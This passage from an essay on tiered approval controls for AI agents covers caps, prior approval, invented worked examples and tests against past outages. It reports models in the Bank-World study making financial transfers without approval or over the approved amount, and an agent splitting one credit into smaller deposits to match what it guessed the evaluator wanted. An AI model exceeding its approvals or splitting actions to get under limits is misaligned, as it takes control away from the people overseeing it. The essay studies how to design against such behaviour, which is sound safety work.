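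An operator can judge the first three conditions itself, but to judge the fourth it would need a regulator or the model's supplier to tell it how many others use the same model in the same way.

The conditions put each permission in one of four tiers, which are similar to Goujon's levels. Each tier also includes the controls of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | When it applies | Controls |
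|---|---|---|
| Act alone within hard limits | None of the conditions holds | Separate credentials, cumulative caps, independent logs |
| Act with review afterwards | Reach is too large, but people can stop and undo a mistake in time | Staged rollout, backups the agent can't delete |
| Prior approval | People can't stop or undo a mistake in time, but the action can wait | An approval step outside the agent, a tested way back to manual operation |
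| No authority to act | People can't stop or undo a mistake in time, and the action can't wait. Also any change to the agent's own limits, permissions, logs or backups | The agent only reads and recommends. People or conventional automation act |

Separate credentials also let the company cut off the agent without locking out its engineers. Cumulative caps limit the total over an hour, a day and a month. A staged rollout starts with a small part of the system, although no practical wait would have revealed the Microsoft defect. Staff have to practise manual operation, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

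The approval step must be in software that the agent can't bypass. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models at simulated banks where some financial actions needed approval. In nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for compliance with this rule, the models carried out such actions in 255 attempts. They broke the rule in 41 (16 per cent), including 31 where they had no prior approval. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 broke no approval rules in 67 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be about 4 per cent.

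### Three worked examples

All the figures in these examples are invented.

A company's agent cleans up a cloud account with 400 disks, of which 12 hold live databases and 388 are for tests. The company sets a floor of $10,000, a reach limit of $100,000 and a restoration time of four hours. It loses $30,000 for every hour its live databases are down.

The agent can delete any disk in ten seconds. Staff would need 20 minutes to notice and stop it, and restoring the live databases from backups would take nine hours and cost $270,000 in lost business. The first three conditions all hold, so the permission needs prior approval. But requests about test disks would soon outnumber the important ones, so the company creates a separate permission for test disks. Each costs $600 to replace, so a cap of ten deletions a day limits the damage to $6,000 a day, and the agent may delete them without approval.

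The company then adds a seven-day delay before a deleted disk is permanently erased. If the agent deletes a live database by mistake, staff can now reattach its disk in 15 minutes. Total downtime is then 35 minutes, and the loss is $17,500 instead of $270,000. The loss still passes the floor after 20 minutes, so live databases stay under prior approval. The agent is not allowed to delete backups or shorten the delay.

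A second company's agent pays 600 bills a day. The floor is again $10,000, and the reach limit is $250,000 a day. Of these payments, 580 go to regular suppliers and are capped at $5,000 each, so the agent could wrongly send up to $2.9 million a day. But the company checks the payments every evening and can deduct any overpayment from the supplier's next bill. Only the reach condition holds, so the agent may act with review afterwards. It sends the payments in four batches, and separate software compares each batch with the invoices before releasing the next.

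The other 20 payments go to new payees or changed bank accounts, where the money may be gone within minutes. The agent may send up to $500 per payment and $5,000 a day without approval, which covers eight of the 20. The remaining 12 need prior approval, which takes two hours a day if the approver spends ten minutes on each.

A third agent changes the set points of batteries that can supply 300 megawatts (MW). A wrong set point takes effect in two seconds, and the control room needs four minutes to correct it. The floor is 20 MW, because the grid can easily absorb an unplanned change of that size. A separate controller therefore limits the agent to changing the output by 5 MW a minute and 20 MW in total, and the agent can act alone within those limits.

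Now suppose that 60 operators use the same model for similar batteries, on a grid with 1,000 MW in reserve. If the model makes the same mistake everywhere at once, output falls by 300 MW a minute. The reserve is gone after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, before any control room can respond. Each operator has stayed within its 20 MW limit, but together they could remove 1,200 MW. Requiring approval for every small adjustment at 60 companies would be unworkable, so the regulator halves the limit to 10 MW each, or 600 MW in total, which is less than the reserve.

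Larger planned changes need prior approval and a check against independent measurements. Relays handle the response to a short circuit, and the agent has no authority over it.

### Testing the threshold on past failures

Of the four main cases in this test, only PocketOS involved an AI agent. The other three test how the threshold would apply to an agent with the same authority.

An agent in place of Knight's order router would meet the first three conditions, because the losses grew faster than staff could respond, completed trades were final and nothing capped the total. Nobody could approve each order at that speed, so the agent would be allowed to trade only within a cumulative cap small enough to keep losses below the floor.

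PocketOS's agent deleted the live data in nine seconds, so its permission also needed prior approval. But the company would have seen this only by checking what the token could do. Crane believed the token only managed web domains, and an assessment based on that belief would have put it in the loosest tier.

A rule based only on the action would miss both of the November 2026 failures. Installing a router at one site in Arkansas looks minor, and the network's operator can disconnect the site if something goes wrong. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), the technician didn't know about the defect in the fibre line, and the head of the FAA said the failure had exposed an undetected weakness in the network's design. Neither the defect nor the weakness would have appeared in a description of the job.

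The threshold instead depends on what the router connects to. The router could send traffic to a network that 22 regional centres use, and a fault there could disrupt flights within minutes, so installing it would need prior approval. But an approver who knew no more than the technician would probably have approved it. A limit on how many connection attempts the network accepts from one site would have been more useful. The failed installation three weeks earlier would also have been a sensible reason for stricter controls on the second attempt.

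Moving Teams traffic to another gateway looked just as ordinary. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that the move, the reduced capacity and the peak in American traffic would normally have been within operating limits, even in combination. The outage began 15 hours after the move, so there seemed to be plenty of time to step in. The move clearly meets only the reach condition, since about 430 million people use Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes Australia. It would therefore need review afterwards, but a reviewer would have seen normal readings and probably left the traffic on the new gateway. A cap on how much traffic the system could send to the remaining servers would have helped, even though nobody knew about the defect.

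With a $10,000 floor, the threshold would also miss some smaller losses, such as that of the developer whose agent chose a database costing $375 a month. A monthly spending cap could have caught that loss.

These results are weak evidence for the threshold because it was designed using the same cases. A fairer test would apply it to future failures, and to thousands of harmless permissions to see how many of those it restricts unnecessarily.

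### Objections

Approvals can become routine. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent sessions that involved no attack, and their policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests blocking clearly dangerous actions, allowing clearly safe ones and sending only the rest to a person. The tiers similarly limit requests, so the payments agent asks about only 12 of its 600 daily payments. Ghanem proposes that approvers form their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures help less as the number of agents grows, because 20 such agents would make 240 requests a day. The approver may also depend on information that the agent selected.

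If a limit applies only to each action, an agent may split a large action into small ones, even without meaning to evade the limit. In a development run of Bank-World, Gemini posted a $204 credit as $121 and $83 because it guessed that the evaluator wanted to see two deposits. That was harmless, but the same behavior could get around a limit on single payments, so the company also needs a cumulative cap. If the payments agent split an $80,000 payment to a new payee into 160 payments of $500, the $5,000 daily cap would stop it after ten. But the agent could still send $1.25 million over 250 working days, so the company needs a monthly cap too. Caps are harder to design for actions without a price, such as a hundred small firewall changes that together expose a network.

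In an emergency, waiting for approval can do harm. Ghanem proposes that people decide in advance which actions the agent may take and within what limits, such as blocking a suspicious address with a block that expires after an hour. Conventional automation can still handle the fastest responses. Advance approval works for emergencies that someone foresaw. In others, the agent has to wait for a person, who may be as confused as FirstEnergy's operators were in 2003. An emergency override would help, but an attacker could fake an emergency to trigger it.

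If the numbers seem arbitrary, an organisation can check how much they matter by changing them until the decision changes. *When Not to Automate* (2026) does this for four examples of its own and finds that the deciding thresholds could rise by at least 14 per cent without changing the outcome. In the cloud example above, the floor would have to rise by 75 per cent, from $10,000 to $17,500, before the agent could delete live databases alone. The grid example is more sensitive, since a reserve of 1,200 MW instead of 1,000 would have allowed the regulator to leave the 20 MW limits in place. This check can't show whether the inputs were estimated honestly, and a company that wants to give its agent more freedom has a reason to understate how long its staff take to respond.

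Strict rules also give up some of the benefits of faster repair, which can be large. Ghanem cites a 2025 US government competition in which automated systems, without human help, found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. Many repairs affect a single server, so the threshold would let an agent make them without approval. For larger repairs, the agent could diagnose the fault and prepare the fix while waiting for approval. But the threshold slows the agent most in the largest outages, when speed matters most. IBTimes Australia reports an estimate that the Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion, or nearly $300 million an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute wait for approval would have cost about $50 million.

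Whether that wait is worthwhile depends on how many bad repairs the approver catches. Suppose a bad repair would prolong an outage by ten hours. Ten-minute approvals then save as much time as they take if they prevent one bad repair in every 60 repairs. An approver who catches 90 per cent of bad repairs would prevent that many if about 1 in 54 of the agent's repairs were bad. An approver who catches only 5 per cent, like the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment, would do so only if a third of the repairs were bad.
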